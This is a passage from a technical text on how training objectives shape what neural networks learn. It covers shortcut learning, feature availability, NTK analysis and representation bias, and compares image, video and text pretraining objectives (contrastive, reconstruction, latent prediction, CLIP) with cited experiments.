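When several solutions have equal loss, gradient descent tends to end at one that was easy to reach, because it starts from random weights and stops once the error is gone. A designer with a list of proxies that fit the training data can therefore try to predict which one the network will extract most easily.

### Two redundant properties

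Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, rendered 100,000 images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one experiment, two of these properties always went together in the training images, so either was enough to predict the label. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. The third property varied independently. Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then froze them and fitted linear probes to the upper layers.

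In every case, probes decoded one property better than the other. When colour and shape each predicted every label, probes decoded colour from AlexNet almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. When shape and texture each predicted every label, probes decoded shape better. The order was the same in ResNet-50. At some layers of AlexNet, probes decoded the weaker property less accurately than before training, although it predicted every label. Training can therefore partly erase a concept that fits the objective perfectly, and a new last layer may not be enough to recover it.

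The order matched how easily probes could read each property from the untrained networks, with colour easiest, then shape, then texture. So the random network that serves as a baseline for probes can also be used to predict, with little compute, which property the network will rely on after training. If a probe is fitted for each candidate property before training, the network is likely to rely on the one with the highest score. This rule is a first guess, because the evidence for it comes from small synthetic tasks.

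Networks can also rely more on a property that is easier to extract than on one that predicts the label more accurately. In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 bits. A weighted sum could extract the easier property, but the harder one required an exclusive-or (XOR), which no weighted sum can compute. The harder property agreed with the label on 90 percent of examples, yet the networks relied more on the easier one even when it agreed on only 80 percent. The training set had only 256 examples, few enough that a network could probably memorise the exceptions.

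### Predictivity and availability

A proxy may dominate because it fits the labels well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. A property's *predictivity* is how often it agrees with the label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. Each of their synthetic inputs is a list of 100 numbers,

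$$x=\alpha_s z_s\,w_s+\alpha_c z_c\,w_c,$$

where $z_s$ is the value of the proxy, $z_c$ is the value of the intended concept, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the proxy more available but no more predictive. Even an ideal classifier would use both properties if both were informative, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the proxy than the statistically optimal classifier did.

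When both properties had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they did so even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth and was much smaller in networks without a nonlinear function between layers. In a version with images, the colours of a circle and a square carried the two properties. ResNet-18 relied on the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one was more predictive.

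The same pattern appeared in Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would, while the bird itself stayed 99 percent predictive. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again. This is good causal evidence, because these changes made the background harder to use without changing the labels. It also suggests making the proxy harder to extract as a remedy, which requires no new labels.

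### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

A linear example shows why scale matters. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x=(3c,\,s)$, where $c=\pm1$ is the colour and $s=\pm1$ is the shape, and the network is just $f(x)=w\cdot x$. A gradient step on one example $x'$ changes the output for another example $x$ in proportion to

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')=x\cdot x'=9\,cc'+ss'.$$

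This function is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much learning from one example changes the output for another. An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a function that changes only in size when we multiply it by the kernel and average over the data. If colour and shape vary independently, both are eigenfunctions. Averaging $k(x,x')\,c'$ over all $x'$ gives $9c$, and averaging $k(x,x')\,s'$ gives $s$. The factors 9 and 1 are the *eigenvalues*. With a squared-error loss, the part of the error that lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the network corrects errors about colour nine times as fast as errors about shape.

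Suppose colour and shape both match the label, which is also $\pm1$, on every training example. The two weights start at zero and grow in the ratio 3 to 1 until $3w_c+w_s=1$. The error is then zero, and training stops with $w_c=0.3$ and $w_s=0.1$, so colour supplies 90 percent of the output. On a test image where colour and shape conflict, colour determines the sign of the output. The bird and background inputs in the earlier derivation received identical gradients only because they had the same scale.

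A nonlinear network's kernel changes as its weights change, but it stays nearly constant if the network is very wide. Hermann and colleagues treated the kernel as constant to prove that a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive properties, while a linear network is equally sensitive to both. The linear result is limited because, under their assumptions, a linear network has only one relevant eigenfunction. Their measure therefore cannot show any effect of rescaling, and it would not detect the 90 percent share in the example above.

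Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extended the analysis to a proxy that is dominant because it holds for most examples. They model the data as clusters. The large clusters contain examples on which the proxy agrees with the label, and the small ones contain the exceptions. For a linear network, they prove that directions towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

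$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance within it. Take two clusters with 90 and 10 percent of the data and centres at distance 1 from the origin. If there is no variation within the clusters, both weights equal 1 and the imbalance has no lasting effect. If the variance is 1, the weights are about 0.47 and 0.09. Hermann and colleagues assumed a small variance in their theory, which removes this effect.

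Lim and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer ReLU network with four clusters in a plane. As predicted, changing the cluster sizes moved the decision boundary only when the variance was large. They also examined the theory that cross-entropy is at fault, since it keeps falling as outputs grow even after every example is classified correctly. They proved that a strong penalty on large outputs only gives a linear network the boundary it would have reached with squared error, which has its own bias.

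For real images, they measured the availability of a property by how well it lines up with the leading eigenfunctions:

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

Here $g$ lists the property's value, $+1$ or $-1$, for each training example, $K$ is the table of kernel values between examples, and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is its overall size. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the labelling that a ResNet-18 had learned scored higher than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues identified that labelling by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the result shows only that the kernel agrees with what training produced. A designer could test whether the kernel can forecast the outcome by computing $A$ for each proxy on the list before training. In theory, the property learned fastest may not have the most influence at the end, because a cluster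 centre further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

### Training examples as players in a game

The kernel account usually assumes a fixed kernel, but in practice the gradients change as the network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models that change as a game. Each training example is a player, and its strategy is the direction in which it pushes the weights. One strategy mainly trains a part of the network that computes the intended concept, and the other mainly trains a part that computes the proxy. An example's payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff in the next round, and a few switch at random.

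In the two stable outcomes, either all examples follow the intended concept or all follow the proxy. Early in training, when the network has mostly learned the proxy, following the intended concept can benefit each example more if all of them do it, while following the proxy is safer in a mixed population. Li and colleagues prove that, as random switching becomes rare, training on the full dataset at every step ends with the proxy, and training on small random batches ends with the intended concept. Small batches change the outcome because each example is part of its own batch. In a batch of ten, it makes up a tenth of the batch even if its strategy is very rare in the dataset, so a rare strategy benefits more from its own effect on the weights.

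The proofs make the strong assumptions that the two parts of the network already exist and share no neurons, that there is exactly one proxy, and that the two strategies push the weights in perpendicular directions. Li and colleagues checked one trained network for separate neurons and found three for the digit and one for the colour among 32, but they used a penalty that itself favours small sets of neurons.

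They tested the predictions on handwritten digits coloured so that colour agreed with the label 90 percent of the time. Colour accounted for 25.43 percent of the variation in the raw pixels and the digit class for 16.61 percent, and the network learned colour first. As predicted, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour and noise in the images increased it. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, whereas after training with batches of 128 they separated by digit. Test accuracy was 97.10 percent with the full batch and 98.06 percent with small batches, but the test images had the same colour correlation as the training images, so this gap is weak evidence of how much each network relied on colour. Smaller batches also allow more updates in each pass through the data, which could explain part of the benefit. Still, batch size is easy to vary, and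 a designer can test its effect on images where colour and digit conflict.

### The CoinRun agent

In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the label, and the same kind of tie can arise between goals. The standard historical example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

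Availability is a plausible explanation. The agent sees only the part of the level around it, so the coin is out of view most of the time, while moving right is useful from the first step. However, the experiment did not vary availability. It also used a small network trained from scratch on one game, so it shows that this failure can happen but is a poor basis for estimating how often it will happen in current agents, which start from pretrained language models.

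### Simple concepts take up more of the representation

In the cases so far, the network could use different concepts to predict a single label or reward. A designer can instead train a separate output for each concept, so that the network has to learn them all, but it may still represent them very unequally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two properties of a list of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both, with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

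They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this experiment in which the easy property explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent. The easy property's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, while it was learning the hard one.

The gap comes partly from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest arises because a complex property can be computed in many ways. An XOR, for example, can combine several different pairs of intermediate results, and a network may spread its activity over these. The gap vanished when the network learned the hard property first and the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant bits in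 their analysis. A property present in 10 percent of examples also took up less of the representation than an equally difficult one present in 50 percent.

The rule has exceptions. In ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, shape accounted for the most variation even though the networks learned it most slowly. In some small networks, training with the common optimiser Adam and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) eventually gave the hard property a slight advantage.

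A property that accounts for little of the variation in the activations can still play a large role in the network's answers. Shifting the activations along the difference of means for either property reversed the network's answers about that property without changing its other answers. The hard property needed a much smaller shift. A sparse autoencoder may therefore miss complex concepts, since leaving out a concept that accounts for little of the variation adds little to its loss.

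### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with the same outputs can also differ in how they divide up the computation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to use as parents. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the network's weights and connections between generations. To make the second, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

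The only input is a position in the picture, so each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are mostly symmetric from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they are irregular patchworks with no clear symmetry before the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, but changing one in the trained network distorts the picture.

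Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because changes that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce it, including in large models. Their evidence from language models is thin. For example, they report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, which an old model might do for many reasons.

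Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network would look just as orderly along directions other than single neurons. The disorder remained along the one alternative set of directions they tried, and also when they changed the weights in random directions. A more serious problem is that the comparison changes too many things at once. People selected the evolved network's pictures, and its architecture grew as it evolved, while the trained network had a fixed architecture and a target to copy. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people, identifies this confound. Its networks were less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but they did not separate features such as the mouth and eyes as neatly as the original skull network.

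Two other results show that gradient descent does not always produce such disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions within a narrow range of network depth and connection density. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and added a term to the first network's loss that is low when the second network does this well. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular internals. A small transformer trained with the added term also learned division modulo 97 in about a twelfth as many steps. This figure compares median runs with and without the term, both using weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The faster learning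 does not establish that the transformer represents each regularity only once.

If networks produce the same outputs, their internal organisation matters mainly when someone changes them later. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function $y=|x|$. They built networks by hand that used one slope for both positive and negative $x$, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly fine-tuned both on positive $x$ only, towards a new slope and back, and measured the error on negative $x$. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and the evolved Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage in a test with images. Training new networks to copy the organised representations also reduced forgetting, which is evidence that the representation itself matters, not just how the network was made.

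The advantage held only for changes that suited the network's organisation, and a large enough change of slope still broke it. There also isn't always one best organisation. Between −1 and 1, $|x|$ is also one period of a repeating triangle wave. A network built around the wave would be just as orderly as one built around $|x|$ and have the same training loss, but its outputs would differ outside that interval.

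## Choose a pretraining objective for images and video

Developers rarely train an image network from scratch for each task. They pretrain one on a large collection of images or videos, then reuse its representation to classify, search, control robots or process images for a chatbot. Nobody can list in advance every concept these uses will need, so a designer has to know which concepts an objective forces the network to keep and which it allows the network to discard. Most pretraining uses one or more of five objectives: predicting class labels, matching altered copies of an image, reconstructing pixels, predicting the representation of a hidden part, and matching images to captions.

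### Class labels

A network trained to predict labels must keep the differences between classes but may discard those within a class. If every gull is labelled "gull", the loss does not favour a representation that distinguishes a herring gull from a black-headed gull. Labels also carry far less information than pictures do. With 1,000 equally common classes, a label carries $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. Designers control which differences the network must keep mainly by choosing how finely the labels divide the pictures.

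One advantage of training on labels is that a property unrelated to them can't lower the loss, except by helping the network memorise individual examples. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) overlaid handwritten digits on photographs from ImageNet, which are labelled by object class, and trained a ResNet-50 to predict the object. Its accuracy hardly depended on how many different digits appeared in the training set. But a property that correlates with the labels can still lower the loss, as the background does in Waterbirds.

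### Matching altered copies of a picture

SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, applies random crops and colour shifts to each copy of a picture. The encoder must keep enough of what two copies share to tell that picture from the others. It may discard whatever the crops and colour shifts change. Robinson and colleagues showed in their suppression theorem that it may also discard any shared property it doesn't need for matching the copies.

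Designers therefore control which concepts the encoder learns mainly through their choice of alterations. Without colour shifts, an encoder can find most matches by colour alone, and Chen and colleagues note that SimCLR then learns much worse representations. But an alteration that removes a proxy for one task can remove the intended concept for another. Random colour shifts help a network that should recognise dogs in any light, but harm one that should judge whether fruit is ripe. Randomly mirroring pictures makes it hard for a network to tell left from right. Every set of alterations favours some concepts over others, and a set that works well on ImageNet favours those that help predict ImageNet's labels.

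Some proxies survive every standard alteration. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR on their photographs with overlaid digits, copying one digit image to nine fixed places on each photograph so that both altered copies usually contained the digit. They varied how many different digit images the training set used, then fitted linear classifiers to the finished representation. As the number of digit images grew, the classifiers became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. This is probably because a digit shared by many photographs gives little help in matching copies, while one that is nearly unique to a photograph is enough to identify its copies. Changing the batch size or adding layers made almost no difference to this trade-off.

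In a second experiment, each picture contained two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. When both were small, a linear classifier could read either from SimCLR's representation with 98.7 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the small digit fell to 87.5 percent when the other digit was 50 pixels wide, and to 24.9 percent at 60 pixels. An untrained network scored about 16.5 percent, so training added very little information about the small digit. Accuracy on the large digit stayed close to 99 percent throughout. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 delayed the drop, but accuracy on the small digit was still only 39.9 percent when the other was 80 pixels wide. Supervised training on the same pictures kept accuracy at 99 percent or above for both digits.

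A small amount of information shared between two copies of a picture can make an encoder ignore everything else in it. Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each picture as extra input channels, identical in both copies. On small colour photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Fifteen bits give $2^{15}=32{,}768$ possible numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 the encoder can nearly always find the match from the number alone. A larger batch would contain more pictures with the same number, and the encoder would have to use the photograph to tell them apart. But each additional bit doubles the batch size required, and 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion pictures. Watermarks, camera artefacts and timestamps could have the same effect in real collections.

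Changing the formula of the loss is not a promising remedy, because the formula matters far less than what the matched copies have in common. Chen and colleagues compared five versions on ImageNet, which all drew matched copies together but spread the representations out in different ways. With a deep enough *projection head* (a small extra network between the representation and the loss, which developers remove after training), all five reached between 70.8 and 71.3 percent accuracy. In preliminary tests, BYOL, a method that uses no unmatched pictures, showed the same vulnerability to random numbers.

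### Rebuilding pixels

An *autoencoder* compresses a picture into a representation and tries to rebuild the picture from it. In principle this is the safest objective, because a perfect reconstruction requires all the information in the picture, so the network can't encode only a name tag and ignore the rest of the photograph. When Chen and colleagues attached random numbers to pictures of digits, the numbers harmed a variational autoencoder, a common generative model, far less than they harmed a contrastive encoder.

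Real reconstructions are imperfect, however, and the loss determines which errors are cheap. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear and the representation has $K$ dimensions. The variation among pictures can be split into perpendicular directions with variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, the principal components. The best encoder keeps the first $K$ and leaves a squared error of

$$\sum_{i>K}\lambda_i .$$

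If the brightness of the background has a variance of 100 and the shape of the bird's bill a variance of 1, losing the bill raises the loss by a hundredth as much as losing the brightness, even if the bill is what identifies the species. Gradient descent also learns the directions with the most variance first, for the same reason that it learned the directions with large eigenvalues first in the neural tangent kernel. In natural images, variance falls off so steeply from one direction to the next that the directions with little variance take very long to learn.

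Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the directions learned first are useful for recognising objects. They filtered the pictures in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, then trained and tested a classifier on the filtered versions. Accuracy was 45 percent with only the top directions, which explain 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent with only the bottom directions, which explain 20 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the two sets overlap.) The part of the picture that affects the reconstruction loss least was therefore more useful for recognition. This conflict between reconstruction and recognition was weaker for pictures without backgrounds and stronger for realistic scenes with many classes, so it is less of a concern for scanned characters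 than for street photographs.

They also showed that for the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could range from 50 percent to almost 90 percent. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes with identical settings, except that one of each pair had an additional loss for predicting the class. Both reconstructed training and test images equally well. A sufficiently large representation has room for both objectives, so anyone with some labels can add a classification loss without measurably worsening reconstruction.

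Without labels, the designer's main control is how to corrupt the input. A *masked autoencoder* sees only some patches of the picture and has to fill in the others, which requires information about how the parts of a scene fit together. Balestriero and LeCun cite an increase from about 50 to 74 percent in ImageNet accuracy when masking is used. Adding random noise to every pixel sounds similar, but they proved that for linear networks it has no effect on which directions survive. The proof has a simple core. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, keeping a direction of variance $\lambda$ reduces the error by

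$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2},$$

which still increases with $\lambda$, so the ranking stays the same. Masking can also do harm. In the linear analysis, masking patches larger than a single pixel made the representation less useful on a dataset of handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and recognition already agreed well. The best patch size varied between datasets, and choosing it without any labels for the later task remains guesswork.

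### Predicting representations

*Latent prediction* hides part of the input, as masking does, but asks the network to predict the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, minimises

$$\big\lVert\, p\big(f(x_{\text{visible}})\big)-\bar f(x_{\text{hidden}})\,\big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is a second network called the predictor, and $\bar f$ is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a moving average of $f$'s recent weights. The attraction is that the encoder can omit details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of each leaf, whereas a pixel loss charges for every one of them. What it must keep is information that helps to predict other parts of the same video.

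The loss also has a useless minimum. If the encoder maps every input to the same vector, the predictor can output that vector and the loss is zero. To prevent this *collapse*, V-JEPA relies on the slowly changing copy of the encoder, and other systems add a term that forces the representations to spread out. But a representation can avoid collapse and still contain mostly things that are easy to predict, such as a static background, which differs between videos but is predictable within each one.

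Robotics gives the clearest evidence of this weakness, because a simulator provides the true positions and movements of objects. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compared models of this family that received camera images with models that received the physical state directly from the simulator. It reports that position could mostly be decoded with an error of 0 to 7 percent, but velocity with an error of 3 to 22 percent. The models that received images did much worse on velocity than those that received the physical state.

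Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, tried to correct this by changing the objective. During training, a second encoder received the objects' positions, shapes and orientations from the simulator. They trained one shared predictor to forecast both encoders' future representations from the past representations of either, and removed the second encoder afterwards. To test the result, they froze the visual encoder and trained a new predictor on it. Its forecast error, relative to assuming that nothing changes, fell from 0.361 to 0.104. The success rate on simulated manipulation tasks rose from 53.6 to 78.2 percent.

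Wen and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training an encoder to output the physical variables directly. This made the variables easier to decode but barely changed forecasts and control. Adding a concept to the representation did not ensure better prediction or planning, which is a good reason to test a video model's predictions as well as its probe scores.

### Intuitive physics in video models

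Developmental psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure which they look at longer. Researchers test video models similarly. The model predicts the rest of a video from its first frames, and its prediction error serves as a measure of surprise. It gets a pair right if its error is larger for the impossible video, such as one where a ball rolls behind a screen and vanishes. Guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out that this test assumes a model that has captured physical principles will predict plausible videos better than implausible ones.

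*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) compared latent prediction with pixel prediction on three such tests. V-JEPA, which predicts latents, scored 98 percent on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder that predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape, but was not significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, solidity or constancy of colour.

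The large gap on IntPhys can't be attributed to the objective alone, because the two models were trained on different videos. When Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA only on short clips of people handling objects, its accuracy fell almost to chance. It did well when trained on tutorial videos, and even 128 hours of them were enough for more than 70 percent accuracy on every property tested in IntPhys. The choice of what to hide had a smaller effect on IntPhys. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by about 5 points, compared with an average of 20 points on action recognition. A masking scheme that works well for some concepts may therefore work badly for others.

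The advantage disappeared on a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.75 percent, V-JEPA 2 scored 57.51 percent, and people scored 96.44 percent. Cosmos, a video generator that predicts in the compressed space of an autoencoder, scored 85.42 percent on the original IntPhys but 49.41 percent on the new benchmark. Cosmos therefore did well on the original test without learning its representation and its predictions together, which V-JEPA does, and this complicates the case for latent prediction.

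Most research in 2026 has used trained probes, rather than measures of surprise, to test whether models encode physical plausibility. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) fitted probes of increasing power to frozen models. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored above both impossible ones, which a random ranking would achieve one time in six. With the strongest probe, the original VideoMAE reached 73.9 percent and three versions of V-JEPA reached 58.8 to 66.0 percent. The order reversed on a second benchmark of nearly identical video pairs with opposite answers, where V-JEPA models reached 92.5 to 95.0 percent and VideoMAE models reached 89.9 and 91.9 percent. The models were again trained on different data, and some IntPhys 2 scores varied by more than 10 points between runs.

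*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) also found no clear winner on IntPhys 2. Every model it tested classified single videos with roughly 55 to 68 percent accuracy. Diffusion models, which learn to generate videos by removing noise, did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Overall, latent prediction produced better physical predictions in simple scenes, but there is no good evidence that it encodes physical plausibility better than the alternatives in realistic ones. Comparing the objectives using the same videos, architecture and compute would be more informative than another benchmark.

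### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. The loss is contrastive, but each picture is matched with its caption instead of another copy of the picture. The image encoder must keep what helps identify the right caption, and may discard anything that captions rarely mention. The designer therefore controls what the encoder keeps by choosing the captions. With captions like "a bird on a branch", the loss doesn't require the encoder to represent the bird's species or the angle of the branch.

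Training on captions can lead a model to group things that look nothing alike. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that CLIP's features group swimming pools with billiards tables, evidently because of the word "pool". Stevens and colleagues found a more useful CLIP feature, which is active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without captions by matching crops and predicting the representations of hidden patches. The closest feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and the closest DINOv2 feature was again unreliable.

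DINOv2 has concepts of its own. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on three models at once: DINOv2, a label-trained image network, and SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but they all shared one list of 6,144 features, and the features found in one model had to rebuild the activations of all three. For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the three models. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the shares of its activations that occur in each model, the measure is

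$$H=\frac{1}{\log 3}\left(q_1\log\frac{1}{q_1}+q_2\log\frac{1}{q_2}+q_3\log\frac{1}{q_3}\right).$$

A value of 1 means that all three models use a feature equally, and 0 means that only one does. More than 1,000 features had values near 1, and few had values below 0.2. Among those few, the features specific to DINOv2 responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, sloping ground, the corners of boxes and the rims of domes. Some of the features specific to SigLIP responded both to an object and to its written name.

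The evidence that DINOv2 lacks cultural concepts is weak, so this comparison does not establish that training with captions produces cultural concepts while training on pictures alone produces geometric ones. Stevens and colleagues inspected features by hand, and a different sparse autoencoder might have found a Brazil feature in DINOv2. Only 26 percent of the DINOv2 concepts in the shared autoencoder closely matched a concept in an autoencoder trained on DINOv2 alone. The models also differ in training data. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures collected from the web, while DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures that its developers selected by similarity to existing collections, according to *MIEB* (2025). If one collection contained more pictures of Brazil, that could explain part of the difference.

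Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this confound. They trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million pictures, with the same architecture, learning rate and number of passes. Linear classifiers on the two representations did about equally well on ImageNet, with 65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 percent for DINO. On finer distinctions they differed:

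| Task | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Questions about text in pictures, after connection to a language model | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of pictures that one encoder represented as very similar and the other as dissimilar. CLIP grouped pictures that showed the same kind of object or contained the same words, even in different styles, while DINO grouped pictures with similar colours and styles. This comparison is the best evidence that captions, and not just CLIP's larger dataset, favour concepts that people name. However, it doesn't test the geometric concepts, and identical training settings may suit one objective better than the other. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, or its text encoder with a pretrained language model, brought no improvement, so here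 too the choice of training pairs seems to matter more than the formula.

A designer who wants named concepts without losing other visual features can combine objectives. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a classification loss to caption matching and reports better results on purely visual tasks. DINOv2 also combines objectives. Some developers use CLIP and DINOv2 side by side, and Stevens and colleagues suggest that this helps because the two models learn different features.

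The middle layers of an existing model are also worth checking before paying for a new training run. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) measured how well linear probes could recover the amount of coarse and fine detail in a picture from CLIP and DINOv2. In both models, recovery was best at a middle layer and worse at the output. CLIP's final step, which maps pictures into the space it shares with captions, lost no more than a random projection to the same size would have, so most of the loss had happened earlier. The comparison is less clear for DINOv2, because its output combined the patches of the picture differently from the middle layer.

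### Objectives, concepts at risk and tests

The tests below are cheap compared with pretraining. Any probe among them needs an untrained network for comparison.

| Objective | Concepts favoured | Concepts at risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Properties that separate the classes, including proxies such as the background | Differences within a class | Probe for a distinction that the labels ignore, and test on pictures where the proxy and the label conflict |
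| Matching altered copies | Easy properties that survive the alterations and differ between pictures | Anything the alterations change; small or difficult properties beside an easy one | Add a known property to both copies, such as a digit, and measure how far accuracy on the intended concept falls |
| Rebuilding pixels | Layout, brightness and other sources of large pixel variance | Small details that distinguish similar objects | Train one classifier on the high-variance part of the pictures and another on the low-variance part, and compare their accuracy |
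| Predicting representations | Properties that help to predict hidden parts, and things that rarely change | Velocity, collisions and detail that is hard to predict | Freeze the encoder, train a new predictor, and compare its error with assuming that nothing changes |
| Matching captions | Things that people name, and written words | Geometry, style and whatever the captions omit | Compare pairs of pictures that differ only in a property the captions leave out |

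## Choose a pretraining objective for text

Nearly all large language models learn by predicting the next token, so a designer working with text mostly has to decide whether to keep that objective, add to it or replace it. The main additions train the model to predict several later tokens, or its own next representation. The main replacements hide some tokens and train the model to fill them in.

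### What next-token prediction requires

Call the text so far the context, $x$, and the next token $y$. A transformer turns the context into a vector $h(x)$ at its final layer. Each token in the vocabulary has its own weight vector $u_y$, and the model gives it the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{h(x)\cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{h(x)\cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

The loss is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the training text. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If we compare two tokens, the denominator cancels:

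$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=h(x)\cdot(u_y-u_{y_0})$$

Any difference between contexts that changes these odds must therefore appear in $h(x)$ in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If the differences between token vectors span the whole space, which is very likely with a large vocabulary, the odds also determine $h(x)$ completely. If two optimal networks have final layers of the same size, their versions of $h(x)$ can then differ only by a linear transformation.

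This guarantee covers only the final layer and the next token. If two contexts have the same next-token probabilities but lead to different later text, an optimal network gives them the same final representation. In practice no network fits the probabilities exactly, so the final representation can still carry extra information through slight changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, but the loss does little to encourage this.

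### Log-probabilities of hidden concepts

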